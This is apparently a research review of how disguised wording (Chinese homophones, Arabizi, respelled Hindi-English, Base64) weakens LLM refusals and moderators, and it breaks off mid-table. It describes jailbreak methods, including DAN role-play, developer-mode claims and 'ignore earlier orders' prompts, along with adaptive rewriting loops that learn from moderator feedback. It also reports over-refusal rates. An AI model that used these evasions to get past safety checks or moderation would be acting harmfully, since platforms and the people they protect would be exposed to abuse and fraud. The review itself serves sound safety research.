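Fillies and colleagues propose scoring a disguise by *U* × (1 − *D*), where *U* is the share of readers who understand it and *D* is the chance of detection. Suppose a heavy disguise evades the moderator 90% of the time but only 10% of readers understand it, while a light one evades the moderator 30% of the time and 90% of readers understand it. The heavy disguise scores 0.09 and the light one 0.27, so the light one is the greater threat even though it evades the moderator a third as often. Collected attacks have an advantage in *U* because their writers wanted somebody to understand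 them, but even CodedLang's annotators found some of the reviews hard to decode.

Only the model needs to understand a disguised request to a chatbot, so testers should check whether it gives a useful answer instead of asking people whether they can read the request.

### How a list of slang ages

Part of a slang list can go out of date while the rest stays useful. De Kock (2024), in *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context*, followed anti-women communities on Reddit for nine months and found that the use of their in-group terms changed less than the use of ordinary words of similar frequency. This suggests that established slang can keep its meaning for months. A list still becomes less complete as people invent new terms, and it may have been incomplete from the start because rare terms are easy to miss. In CodedLang, 111 of the 184 distinct codes appeared only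 once.

An existing word can also take on a new coded meaning. Kruk and colleagues relied on the Allen AI Glossary of Dogwhistles, which defined "terrorist" as an anti-Muslim dog whistle, but some Reddit users were applying it to liberals. Counting such uses as correct raised the accuracy of their hand-checked sample from 85% to 89%. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) note in *HALTT* that old meanings often survive beside new ones. "Snowflake" is now a political insult but still describes the weather, so a word filter must either block forecasts or miss insults. Their lexicon of 19 such words depends on Wiktionary, an online dictionary, so it can't include undocumented codes.

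How much this ageing hurts language models is less clear. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray et al., 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from different years. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts was 0.76 on posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022, but changes in language seem to explain little of the drop. One small model apparently labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29% of the sample. With GPT-4o's 2017 error rates, that change alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.64.

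The second experiment is better evidence because it compared 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one used an ordinary word and the other used a recently coined term with the same meaning. Six of the 20 models gave the two sentences different verdicts in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9%.

Automatic updating would help, but it works poorly so far. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether programs given a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts could find the rest. The paper's own system, EarShot, looks for posts similar to those containing the known terms and picks out likely terms from them. On seven million tweets, one version found 60% of the remaining terms, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were right. A stricter version found 1.5% of the remaining terms, and 10% of its suggestions were right.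 Recent terms were especially hard to find.

Collected posts can be useful for training even if nobody has extracted their slang. De Kock and colleagues trained a small language model on unlabelled posts from Incels before training it to rate how radical a text was. Its macro F1 rose from 56.9% to 62.1%, although the test texts were mostly jihadist and alt-right.

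## Disguised requests to language models

Disguised wording easily got past the external filters on Chinese chatbots, but those tests did not cover the models' own training to refuse requests. Experiments in Chinese, Arabic and Hindi showed that disguise can also weaken trained refusals. How often this happens depends on how well the model refused the plain request and whether it can still understand the disguised one.

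### Harmful questions in disguised Chinese

In *CSSBench*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked ten small models harmful questions, using four methods to disguise only the sensitive words. The largest model had about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

| Disguise | How it works | Harmless example, for 和谐 ("harmony") |
|---|---|---|
| Pinyin mixing | Latin letters replace some or all of the characters | "hexie", "hx" or 和xie |
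| Homophones | Characters that sound or look similar replace the originals | 河蟹 ("river crab") |
| Symbol mixing | Emoji, letters, digits or spaces replace or separate the characters | 和/谐 |
| Invisible characters | Characters with no width separate the visible ones | Looks the same as 和谐 |

The disguises imitate real habits, but the researchers adapted the questions from public Chinese safety benchmarks or generated them with language models, rather than collecting actual attacks. They then screened the questions by hand. How often each disguise appears therefore doesn't show how often users choose it.

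Each of six subjects, including fraud, privacy and medical misinformation, had about 150 questions. Some questions were multiple-choice, some required the model to judge a statement, and some were open. A guard classifier, Qwen3Guard, labelled the answers. The models gave unsafe answers to about one in three disguised questions, with averages from 31% to 39% depending on the model. On open questions, which most resemble a user asking for help, the rate was roughly 45% to 65%.

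The researchers also asked the same questions in plain wording. The table shows the attack success rate for six of the models, averaged over the subjects. The rates for plain wording are approximate because they are calculated backwards from the published changes.

| Model | Plain | Disguised | Average relative change across subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 35% | +48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29% | 39% | +45% |
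| Pangu-7B | 31% | 38% | +30% |
| MiniCPM4-0.5B | 38% | 39% | −1% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 34% | 31% | −6% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 39% | 36% | −7% |

Disguising the questions reduced safety most in the safest model, Qwen3-8B, and brought it down to the level of the others. Zhou and colleagues explain that the weaker models already gave many unsafe answers to plain questions, which left little room to get worse. That can't be the whole explanation, since Hunyuan-1.8B still handled about two thirds of the plain questions safely. A disguise can only undo refusals that depend on recognising the sensitive words, and Qwen3-8B probably had more such refusals. Some models may also have misread the disguised questions, which would have offset part of the drop in safety. The results don't separate these effects, because the judge checked only whether an answer was unsafe, not whether it addressed the question.

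Disguised questions succeeded least often against Hunyuan-1.8B (31%), but apparently because the model refused a great deal. The study also included 250 harmless questions that sound sensitive, and combined unsafe answers and over-refusals into a composite error rate, which was 30.6% for Qwen3-8B and 41.1% for Hunyuan-1.8B. These rates imply that Hunyuan-1.8B failed about three quarters of the harmless questions, compared with about 16% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are uncertain because, as the paper describes it, the judge labelled answers to the harmless questions as safe or unsafe rather than as answered or refused.

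### Prompts written by a native speaker

*CSSBench* adds disguises to finished questions. For *Beyond English and Evasion*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026) instead had a native speaker who knows Chinese internet culture write 1,897 prompts from scratch. They argue that a language model asked to invent evasions produces examples shaped by its own training and misses the more inventive ones. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. It introduces the dataset, ChiSafe-PAS, and leaves testing models to future work.

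These prompts weren't collected from real attacks either. One person wrote them in imitation of evaders and had no need to get past a safeguard. But they include a tactic that *CSSBench* leaves out, a hedging tone, which presents a harmful request as curiosity or research. Of 480 prompts about self-harm and violence, 103 used this tone. Only 34 relied mainly on pinyin, and 20 on misspellings, homophones or look-alike characters. Another 123 had little or no disguise. One person's choices can't establish how common each tactic is, but a test made only of respelled words would miss hedging.

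The correct response to each of the 1,544 fully labelled prompts is to refuse, to redirect the user to support or context, or to answer. In one prompt that should be answered, a person who punches a pillow to relieve stress writes "pillow" as "zhen", from its pinyin *zhěn*.

Only 113 prompts are labeled for a plain answer, so the set is a weak test of over-refusal. All 501 prompts about drugs and illicit trade are labeled for refusal, and all 397 satirical prompts are labeled for redirection. One satirical prompt asks for a fable about recent political events. A model that wrote the fable would be marked wrong, though many people would consider writing it reasonable. A second annotator checked the labels but did not label the prompts independently, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree.

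### Arabic in Latin letters

Many young Arabic speakers text in Latin letters, a style called Arabizi. They use digits for sounds that English lacks, as in "7lw" for حلو ("sweet"). *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed et al., 2024) tests whether this everyday way of writing weakens language models' refusals.

They translated 520 harmful English requests into Arabic and converted them letter by letter into three Latin spellings: Arabizi with digits, Arabizi without digits, and a formal transliteration with accented letters. They then read the answers themselves, because a program could easily misjudge them. In one case, a model responded to a question about making a bomb with directions concerning an Egyptian desert of that name. These are the results for GPT-4:

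| Spelling | Refused | Only translated or converted | Misunderstood | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 95.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Arabizi with digits | 17.1% | 18.5% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| Arabizi without digits | 32.3% | 11.2% | 46.4% | 10.2% |
| Formal transliteration | 35.8% | 23.5% | 28.7% | 12.1% |

With digits, GPT-4 stopped refusing most requests but almost never gave a harmful answer, because it usually misunderstood them. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have given an attack success rate of 83% instead of 3.5%.

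Misunderstood requests also obscure how much less readily GPT-4 refused requests written in Latin letters. Among refusals and unsafe answers alone, the unsafe share was 2.6% for Arabic script, 17% for Arabizi with digits, 24% for Arabizi without digits and 25% for formal transliteration.

Claude 3 Sonnet was safer. The share of its answers that were unsafe rose from 0.2% in Arabic script to 4.6% in Arabizi without digits, and it refused 90% of the formally transliterated requests. At least 14% of those refusals were about copyright, which suggests that it sometimes refused without understanding the request.

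Formal transliteration was the most effective spelling for GPT-4, but it is the one people are least likely to use in a chat. According to Al Ghanim and colleagues, mainly non-native speakers use it, to learn or transcribe the language. The test may underestimate how effective real Arabizi is. People's spelling varies, whereas these prompts followed one fixed mapping, and a model may process real messages more easily because its training data included many of them. Checking this would require testing models on messages that people actually wrote.

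### Hindi and English spelled by ear

Many Indians mix Hindi and English in Latin letters, and some spell English words as they sound, such as "dezain" for "design". *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) applies these habits to 460 harmful requests from three public datasets. Aswal and Jaiswal first rewrote each request as a hypothetical scenario in English, then mixed in Hindi, and finally respelled the sensitive words by hand. All three versions describe the same scenario, so comparing them isolates the effect of the language and spelling.

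Each model answered each prompt at six randomness settings. The last column gives the share of answers, leaving out refusals, that were on topic.

| Model | English | Mixed | Mixed and respelled | On topic when respelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 24% | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 74% |

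As in *CSSBench*, the models that were safest in plain wording lost the most safety. Misunderstanding can't be the main explanation for GPT-4o mini and Llama, because they nearly always stayed on topic when they didn't refuse. Gemma and Mistral often strayed off topic, and respelling made them no less safe than mixing alone did. GPT-4o mini judged the answers, including its own, but its ratings agreed closely with people's in two checks.

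Adding well-known jailbreak instructions, such as telling the model to play an unrestricted character, usually made the respelled requests less effective against GPT-4o mini and Llama. The success rate against GPT-4o mini fell from 50% to between 0% and 18%, depending on the instructions. These models had probably learned to refuse such instructions, so adding them made the attack easier to recognize. A red teamer who always combined tactics to strengthen the attack would have missed the models' weakness to respelling alone.

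The spelling also defeated a separate safeguard. OpenAI's moderation service flagged about 61% of the English prompts but only 7.4% of the respelled ones.

Aswal and Jaiswal then fine-tuned copies of Llama to produce the disguises automatically. On 521 other harmful requests, the machine-made versions succeeded 46% of the time against the original Llama, compared with 63% for the handmade set. The requests and settings differed, so the gap doesn't prove that people write better disguises. But the fine-tuned models sometimes corrupted words too heavily or at random, so the results no longer resembled phonetic spelling.

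### Why refusals lag behind reading

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed an explanation they call mismatched generalization. A model first learns from an enormous, varied body of text, then goes through safety training on a much smaller and narrower set of examples. It can therefore learn to read a form of writing without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it.

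Their clearest example was Base64, a computer encoding. They encoded 32 harmful requests and asked for encoded answers. GPT-4 complied with 34% of them, compared with 3% when they were in plain wording. It was vulnerable because it was capable enough to understand the encoding. The less capable GPT-3.5 complied with only 3% of the encoded requests because it could not make sense of them, and 91% of its answers were unclear.

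If this account is right, models will become vulnerable to new disguises as they learn to read them, unless safety training keeps up. The account also explains why OpenAI's moderation service failed on respelled Hindi and English. Wei and colleagues argue that a safeguard needs to be as sophisticated as the model it protects.

Their attacks were less effective with the spellings that people use. When numbers replaced letters, GPT-4 complied with 9% of the requests, only about two more requests than in plain wording, and Claude 1.3 complied with none. The strongest attack on GPT-4, which succeeded 94% of the time, combined Base64 with instructions that made refusing difficult, such as a required opening line. The researchers attribute the effect of these instructions to a different cause, a conflict between the model's training to be safe and its training to follow instructions. The unfinished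 list in *FigStep* probably worked in a similar way.

Wei and colleagues could test their explanation only indirectly because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data. For *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five open models themselves. All the harmful training examples were in standard Arabic, and the researchers then tested the models on Arabizi.

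The training carried over only partly to Arabizi. Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate for harmful prompts rose from 69.9% to 92.4% on a test mostly in standard Arabic, but only from 30.0% to 43.3% on a separate Arabizi test. All five models refused more harmful Arabizi prompts after the training, but none reached 90%. Llama 3 8B came closest at 88.6%, though it also refused 57.1% of harmless Arabizi prompts. The pattern fits mismatched generalization, but Zbib and colleagues note that they didn't train a model on Arabizi for comparison, so they can't be sure the gap in the training data is the cause.

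Aswal and Jaiswal looked for the cause inside Llama 3 8B. The model splits "haet", a respelling of "hate", into the fragments "ha" and "et", which contributed much less to a refusal than the normal word did. The researchers call this splitting the root of the problem, although their next experiment suggests it is only part of the cause.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer of Llama, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless English prompts by the model's internal activity, then tested it on respelled prompts. The classifiers were about 99% accurate on the respelled prompts in layers 7 to 17, but no better than guessing in layers 24 to 32. Llama evidently reassembled the fragments well enough to represent the harmful meaning, but its later layers did not treat that meaning as they did in English prompts.

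The researchers then retrained only the layers after 17 to make respelled prompts produce the same output as their English versions. On the machine-made prompts, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 22%, while 91% of the answers that were not refusals stayed on topic. They used no new examples of refusals, so the model seems to have applied its existing refusals to the new spelling. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it comes from one small model and one pair of languages.

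### Answers that miss the question

High success rates for romanized requests can be misleading. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated 385 harmful requests into 17 other languages and converted them to other scripts. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 97% of the romanized Chinese requests and 99% of the romanized Korean and Hindi ones. But the study removed only answers that were very short, garbled or in the wrong language, then counted every remaining answer that wasn't a refusal as a success.

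An answer can pass that test and be harmless. *Minionese* suggests that romanization destroys the model's internal representation of harm before it can trigger a refusal. The representation could also be missing because the model didn't understand the request. An answer may contain very little. In *The Invisible Gap* (2026), a study of romanized Indian languages, researchers asked Qwen3.5-35B for a romantic message in Telugu, and it repeated the request word for word in English.

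Zbib and colleagues checked 44 answers in which their models didn't properly refuse a harmful prompt, and found that 25 were harmful. The others were partial refusals, confused answers or safe redirections. The program that labelled refusals was less reliable on Arabizi, where its labels matched people's 77.5% of the time, compared with at least 87.5% on the other forms of Arabic.

Romanization can also appear to make models safer. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and found that the average attack success rate fell from 75.5% in native scripts to 41.6% in Latin letters. Each attack wrapped a harmless task in suspicious instructions, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier orders. An attack succeeded if the model agreed to comply, and an answer in the wrong format counted as an abstention. The lower rate could therefore mean that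 the models resisted the instructions better, refused more harmless tasks or failed to understand the text, so it is weak evidence that romanization would protect against a harmful request.

Models vary widely in how well they read disguised text. *RiskChainBench* (Liu, Ma et al., 2026) asked ten models to decode Chinese messages in which emoji, homophones, split characters and extra symbols hid a web address. The worst model recovered 35.2% of the addresses and the best 95.2%. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar et al., 2026) gave models ordinary tasks in romanized mixtures of English and Indian languages. At the heaviest level of mixing, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 68.7% in English to 61.2%, while a small Mistral model's fell by 17.5 percentage points.

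Misreading disguised requests therefore protects mainly weaker models, and they will lose that protection as they improve. Capable models have to be trained to refuse these requests.

### Evidence from newer models

Nano Banana Pro, an image generator based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, is the newest model that these studies tested with respelled harmful requests. Aswal and Jaiswal typed 110 requests for harmful images in English, in a mixture of Hindi and English, and in the same mixture with words spelled as they sound. The mixed and respelled versions succeeded more often than the English ones. With the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, mixing in Hindi sometimes made the requests less successful, partly because Google's separate filter blocked some that the model itself had not refused.

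For text, the closest evidence concerns Arabic dialects, which differ from standard Arabic in vocabulary and grammar. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) tested seven models on 500 harmful prompts in dialect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-plus gave four unsafe answers in total, while the older GPT-4o mini gave 23. The automatic judge agreed with a person on 77.7% of the answers checked, so the exact counts are doubtful. The low rates suggest that models now refuse harmful requests well beyond standard Arabic, but the paper did not test unusual spelling.

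*Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for seven mostly older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People wrote all 801 prompts and rated the answers, and most of the models failed on about half of the unsafe prompts. Disguised requests were among the most effective attacks, but direct requests were too, so disguise can't explain all of the failures. Automated judges did poorly compared with the human raters, which may explain some of the difference from the dialect study.

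None of these studies tested respelled harmful requests on a flagship language model released in 2026. Such a model can probably read nearly all of the disguises described here, so the results would depend much less on whether it misunderstands the requests and much more on whether it refuses them in every disguise it can read.

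## Real evasions rewritten by machine

The disguised requests in those experiments stayed the same after a model refused them, but a spammer whose post is removed can reword it and try again. Jian and colleagues at Alibaba simulated this in *EvoHarmBench*, published in August 2026. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite real users' disguised posts to get them past an LLM moderator. Seven leading models missed an average of 38.4% of the original posts. After 12 rounds of rewriting, the average attack success rate was 80.3%.

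### Where the posts came from

The 5,002 posts come from Chinese e-commerce, social media and local-service platforms. Each one got past the platform's moderation, and a user later reported it. Jian and colleagues used a language model to pick out posts that showed signs of evasion, then hired five professional moderators to label them. Two moderators labelled each post and a third checked the result. The labels give the type of violation, the meaning in plain words and the method of disguise, such as homophones, split characters, inserted symbols or code words.

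The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: adverts that draw customers off the platform, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. None of the categories is political. The team argues that the platforms' terms of service permit this use of people's posts.

A user report is evidence that at least one reader understood the post well enough to object. But collecting reported posts misses disguises that only the intended readers can follow, because those readers have little reason to complain. What people report also depends on whose side they are on, according to *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), which tested reporting in mock online environments. This bias probably affects the abuse category most. The language model that screened the posts may also have dropped those whose disguises it couldn't recognise.

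Because of survivorship bias, 38.4% may also overstate how many disguised posts these moderators would miss in everyday use.

The researchers then sorted the posts into groups with similar meanings and disguises. They found 47 distinct patterns and divided them into 229 groups of 5 to 25 posts. The groups are less varied than their number suggests, since all 42 groups of abusive posts come from only three patterns. A few patterns dominated the raw data, so the size limit also made the mix of patterns differ from what users posted.

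### Evading the moderator without losing the meaning

For each rewrite, *b* is 1 if the moderator passes it and 0 if the moderator blocks it. Another language model compares the rewrite with the original and rates from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning survives. The rating becomes a number from 0 to 1:

*c* = (rating − 1) ÷ 4

A rewrite counts as a success if *b* = 1 and *c* is at least 0.5, which requires a rating of 3 or more. The ASR is the share of rewrites that succeed.

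A second score, the average of *b* × *c* over a group, guides the search for better rewrites. Suppose that, in a group of four posts, the moderator blocks the first rewrite and passes the other three, which have ratings of 5, 3 and 1. The group's score is (0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.375, and its ASR is 50%. The last rewrite scores 0 because nobody could understand it. Fillies and colleagues' formula for algospeak likewise multiplies evasion by understanding.

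### How the rewriting improves

The program develops one written strategy for each group of posts rather than for each post, much as a trick spreads among users. It builds on *GEPA* (2025), in which a language model examines failed attempts and revises the instructions that led to them.

In each round, a language model rewrites all the posts in a group according to the current strategy. The moderator gives a verdict and a short reason for each rewrite, and the comparison model rates how much of the meaning remains. A third model classifies the main problem as detection or lost meaning and proposes a new strategy. The program adopts the proposal only if it raises the group's score. Similar loops exist for attacking chatbots, but they usually revise one request at a time.

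This simulated attacker has some advantages over a real one. It is given the moderator's reason for every block, whereas a user may learn only that the post is gone. Its final score also comes from the same posts it used to develop its strategy, so the strategy might work less well on new posts of the same kind. The study has no control that produced as many rewrites without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from having more tries. Success rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off.

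### From 38% to 80%

The table shows the share of original posts that each moderator missed, followed by the ASR after 12 rounds, overall and for three of the five categories.

| Moderator | Originals missed | Overall ASR | Abuse | Gambling and fraud | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
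| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% | 71.2% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% | 92.1% | 93.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% | 97.6% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% | 89.8% | 91.7% |

The ASR averaged 82.2% for adverts and 78.0% for spam.

The moderators ranked in almost the same order on the original posts as they did under the adaptive attack. The cheaper test, on the original posts, would therefore have been good enough for choosing a moderator, but its results were far below the rate at which a persistent attacker would succeed.

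The choice also depends on the kind of abuse a platform faces. GPT-5.5 and Gemini had nearly identical overall rates, but Gemini was much better against gambling and fraud, and GPT-5.5 against pornography.

The original posts did not reveal some of the moderators' greatest weaknesses. The moderators caught every original in a group of posts promoting gambling sites, but 85.7% of the rewrites succeeded. In a group of adverts directing people to social media accounts, the success rate rose from zero for the originals to 94.2% for the rewrites.

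### The same posts with another rewriter

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did the rewriting in the main experiment. Jian and colleagues chose it partly because it was less likely than the leading models to refuse. To see how much this choice mattered, they repeated the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other models as rewriters.

| Posts sent to Gemini 3.1 Pro | ASR |
|---|---|
| Originals, without rewriting | 37.1% |
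| Rewritten by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Rewritten by Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.5 | 12.3% |

Changing the rewriter affected the attack success rate much more than changing the moderator, which moved it by only 16 points from best to worst. With Qwen3-32B, posts rewritten over 12 rounds did barely better than those users had written themselves.

GPT-5.5 did worse than the users because it mostly declined to help. For 79.5% of requests, it refused, gave a warning or wrote something that broke no rules. About 60% of its other responses succeeded, so its overall success rate of 12.3% was due more to unwillingness than to lack of skill. A red team that relied on such a model would badly underestimate the danger. This fits Zaghouani and colleagues' argument that attacks written by a language model reflect that model's own training.

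However, the same model did the rewriting, proposed new strategies and rated how much meaning survived, so replacing it also replaced the judge. Some of the gap between 73.0% and 39.9% could come from Qwen3-32B giving lower ratings.

### Do the rewrites work on other moderators?

An attack tuned to one moderator might exploit a quirk that others don't share. To check, the researchers took 1,000 final rewrites that the program had developed against each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and sent them unchanged to the other two. The attack success rate was between 48.7% and 55.4% on the new moderators, compared with 72.3% to 76.6% on the original ones.

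Jian and colleagues calculate that the rewrites kept 66% to 73% of their success against moderators they weren't tailored to. But these moderators had already missed 32% to 37% of the original posts. The rewrites raised that miss rate by 14 to 21 percentage points, roughly two fifths to half of the increase that the tailored attack achieved. Much of the attack's effect therefore came from weaknesses the moderators share, and about as much depended on feedback from the particular target.

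### Moderators with orders to let doubtful posts through

The instructions told the moderators to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient, which protects harmless posts but raises the miss rate. Jian and colleagues point out that the moderators had the same instructions for the original posts, so leniency alone can't explain the rise from 38.4% to 80.3%. It could still explain part of the rise, because a heavier disguise makes the evidence less clear and gives the moderators more reason to pass the post.

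Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's verdicts. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut the false alarm rate of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, from 26% to 4% on one benchmark, but raised its miss rate from 6% to 46%. By contrast, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that two newer models gave the same verdict on about 95% of random posts however detailed the policy was. But random posts are probably easy to judge, while the attack on the moderators deliberately produces borderline ones.

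*EvoHarmBench* contains no harmless posts, so it can't measure how many false alarms a moderator would raise. GPT-5.5 may have missed the fewest originals because it interpreted them most accurately or because it flags posts more readily in general.

A moderator could also pass an advert as instructed and have the result count as a miss. Its instructions forbid posts that give clear contact details but permit vague invitations to get in touch. However, the guide for rating rewrites gives high ratings to promotional posts without contact details if the promotion is still recognisable. The paper doesn't say how many of the 1,001 adverts lack contact details.

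### Checking the readability score

People checked a sample of the rewrites that had got past the moderators.

| Automatic rating | Rewrites | People found still harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Readable (*c* at least 0.5) | 272 | 228 (84%) |
| Not readable | 166 | 128 (77%) |

The automatic rating barely separated the two groups. Even a judge that called every rewrite harmful would have been right 81% of the time. The counts also don't quite fit the described sampling, which should have produced at most 260 rewrites in the first group.

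Jian and colleagues treat their ASR as a conservative lower bound because the automatic rating rejected many rewrites that people considered harmful, but it also accepted some that people considered harmless. If the percentages in the table hold for the seven leading moderators, people would confirm 0.838 × 80.3% = 67% of rewrites as successes. The remaining 19.7% of rewrites could add at most 0.771 × 19.7% = 15 points, and only if the moderators had passed all of them. The success rate by human judgment is therefore between 67% and 82%. That whole range is far above 38.4%, but 80.3% is near the top of it.

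The comparison model is also given the original post, which readers on a platform would not see. The first instruction to the rewriting model requires only text that someone who has seen the original could easily connect with it. Readers who haven't seen the original might understand fewer of these rewrites than the ASR implies, just as readers in the Weibo experiment often couldn't name the hidden keywords.

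### Fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples

Jian and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models on 5,000 posts from a real moderation platform, half of them harmful, but the training barely helped. The ASR fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, and rose from 91.2% to 91.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The clearest improvement was for pornography, where the ASR against Qwen3-4B fell from 98.6% to 79.0%.

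The study leaves open whether training on real evasions works. The 5,000 training posts were ordinary moderation data, not selected for disguises. The researchers also ran the attack afresh on each fine-tuned model, so the attacker could look for remaining weaknesses. A model might have learned to recognise many common disguises and still have missed the new ones the attacker kept inventing. The study doesn't report how the fine-tuned models did on the 5,002 original posts, which would have shown whether they had learned anything about existing disguises. The models were also trained to answer only yes or no, but in the test they had to give a reason and then a verdict.

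An older experiment shows how much the kind of training data can matter. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked online workers for 3,000 offensive messages, and for another 3,000 that a classifier would wrongly pass as safe. They collected the second set in three rounds, retraining the classifier after each, and then compared classifiers trained on each set.

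| Offensive messages in training | F1 on ordinary messages | F1 on messages written to fool a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Written to fool a classifier | 83.7 | 67.6 |

Classifiers trained on ordinary examples did worse on evasive messages than classifiers trained on the same number of evasive examples. The evasive messages contained less swearing and more negation and figurative language, so the classifier had to learn different patterns from them. The advantage of training on evasive examples has limits, since the test messages came from the same rounds as the training messages. Workers could still fool each retrained classifier, although they found it harder every time.

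Later studies found similar results. In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), hate speech classifiers became more accurate when trained on later rounds of such messages. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) compared equal amounts of German data and found that rounds of examples written by hand helped more than the others, while a mixture of collection methods gave the most consistent gains. Researchers had asked all these writers to try to fool a classifier, so their messages aren't collected attacks in the sense used here.

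The closest evidence for Chinese evasions comes from *Yuvion LLM* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by the same Alibaba team. The team trained moderation models on a mixture that included disguised posts, then tested them on machine rewrites of real evasions. Their score multiplies the share of rewrites that get through by how well the meaning survives, so lower is better. Training reduced it from 34.4% to 28.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.7% to 20.6% for Qwen3-32B. But the training also added knowledge of moderation policy and several other kinds of data, and the team didn't train a version without the disguised posts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from them.

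Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 34.4% on this test and had an ASR of 91.2% in *EvoHarmBench*. The figures measure different things under different attacks, which is a reason not to treat either as the model's general failure rate.

### Would invented posts have done as well?

Jian and colleagues didn't try their attack on machine-invented posts, so it is unclear whether they needed real ones. The published starting strategy is a general request to disguise text and takes nothing from a particular group of users. After 12 rounds, the disguises may come more from DeepSeek than from the people who wrote the posts. The researchers didn't test whether the final rewrites resemble anything users would write.

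The experts already wrote down what each post means in plain words, which makes a better comparison possible. Giving these plain versions to the moderators would show how many of the original misses were due to the disguise. Having the machine rewrite the plain versions would show whether the users' own disguises had helped its rewrites evade moderation.

In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write toxic Chinese replies and rewarded it for indirect wording that got past GPT-4o mini. Smaller models then disguised the replies with homophones, reordered characters, traditional characters or emoji. Across seven detectors, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the attack success rate averaged 69.5%. On five public datasets of toxic posts, it ranged from 52.1% to 59.6%.

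Indirect wording raised the ASR from 59.5% to 68.4%, while the disguised characters added only another 1.1 points. Some Weibo users considered satire one of the most effective tactics, and this may also be true against LLM moderators.

The machine-written posts were also slightly better for training. Qwen3-8B averaged 92.0% accuracy on the five public datasets after training on them, against 90.8% after training on the same amount of mixed public data. Training on the posts gave worse results on two of the five datasets, and nobody attacked the retrained model to see whether the gain would last.

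The generated posts also drew on human writing, because the model had learned from toxic posts in the same five datasets. Those datasets are a weak substitute for collected attacks, because four consist mainly of ordinary online abuse, and in the fifth, from Yang and colleagues, a program added the disguises.

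## Prompts mined from jailbreak communities

Some chatbot users have developed their own ways of getting past a model's refusals. Researchers have collected these methods from forums and chat logs, and can compare them with the ones people use to avoid censors.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a jailbreak into a payload, the harmful request, and an exploit, the surrounding wording meant to prevent a refusal. A universal exploit works with many payloads, so one person can post it online and others can paste in their own requests. A homophone is much less reusable, since "river crab" only helps someone who wants to write "harmony".

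### 1,405 prompts from forums and websites

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built JailbreakHub, a collection of 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, largely from users' own tags. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% posted only one, but 28 kept working on theirs for more than 100 days.

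The researchers sorted prompts with similar wording into 131 "communities", which are groups of texts, not people. Only 11 contained nine or more prompts. The earliest of these included DAN, short for "do anything now", which told ChatGPT to play a character that didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. Other prompts claimed to switch on a developer mode, or set the request in an invented world.

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 large groups by combining them with 390 questions that GPT-4 had written about forbidden subjects. The table shows the attack success rates for four of the six models.

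| Model | Question alone | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
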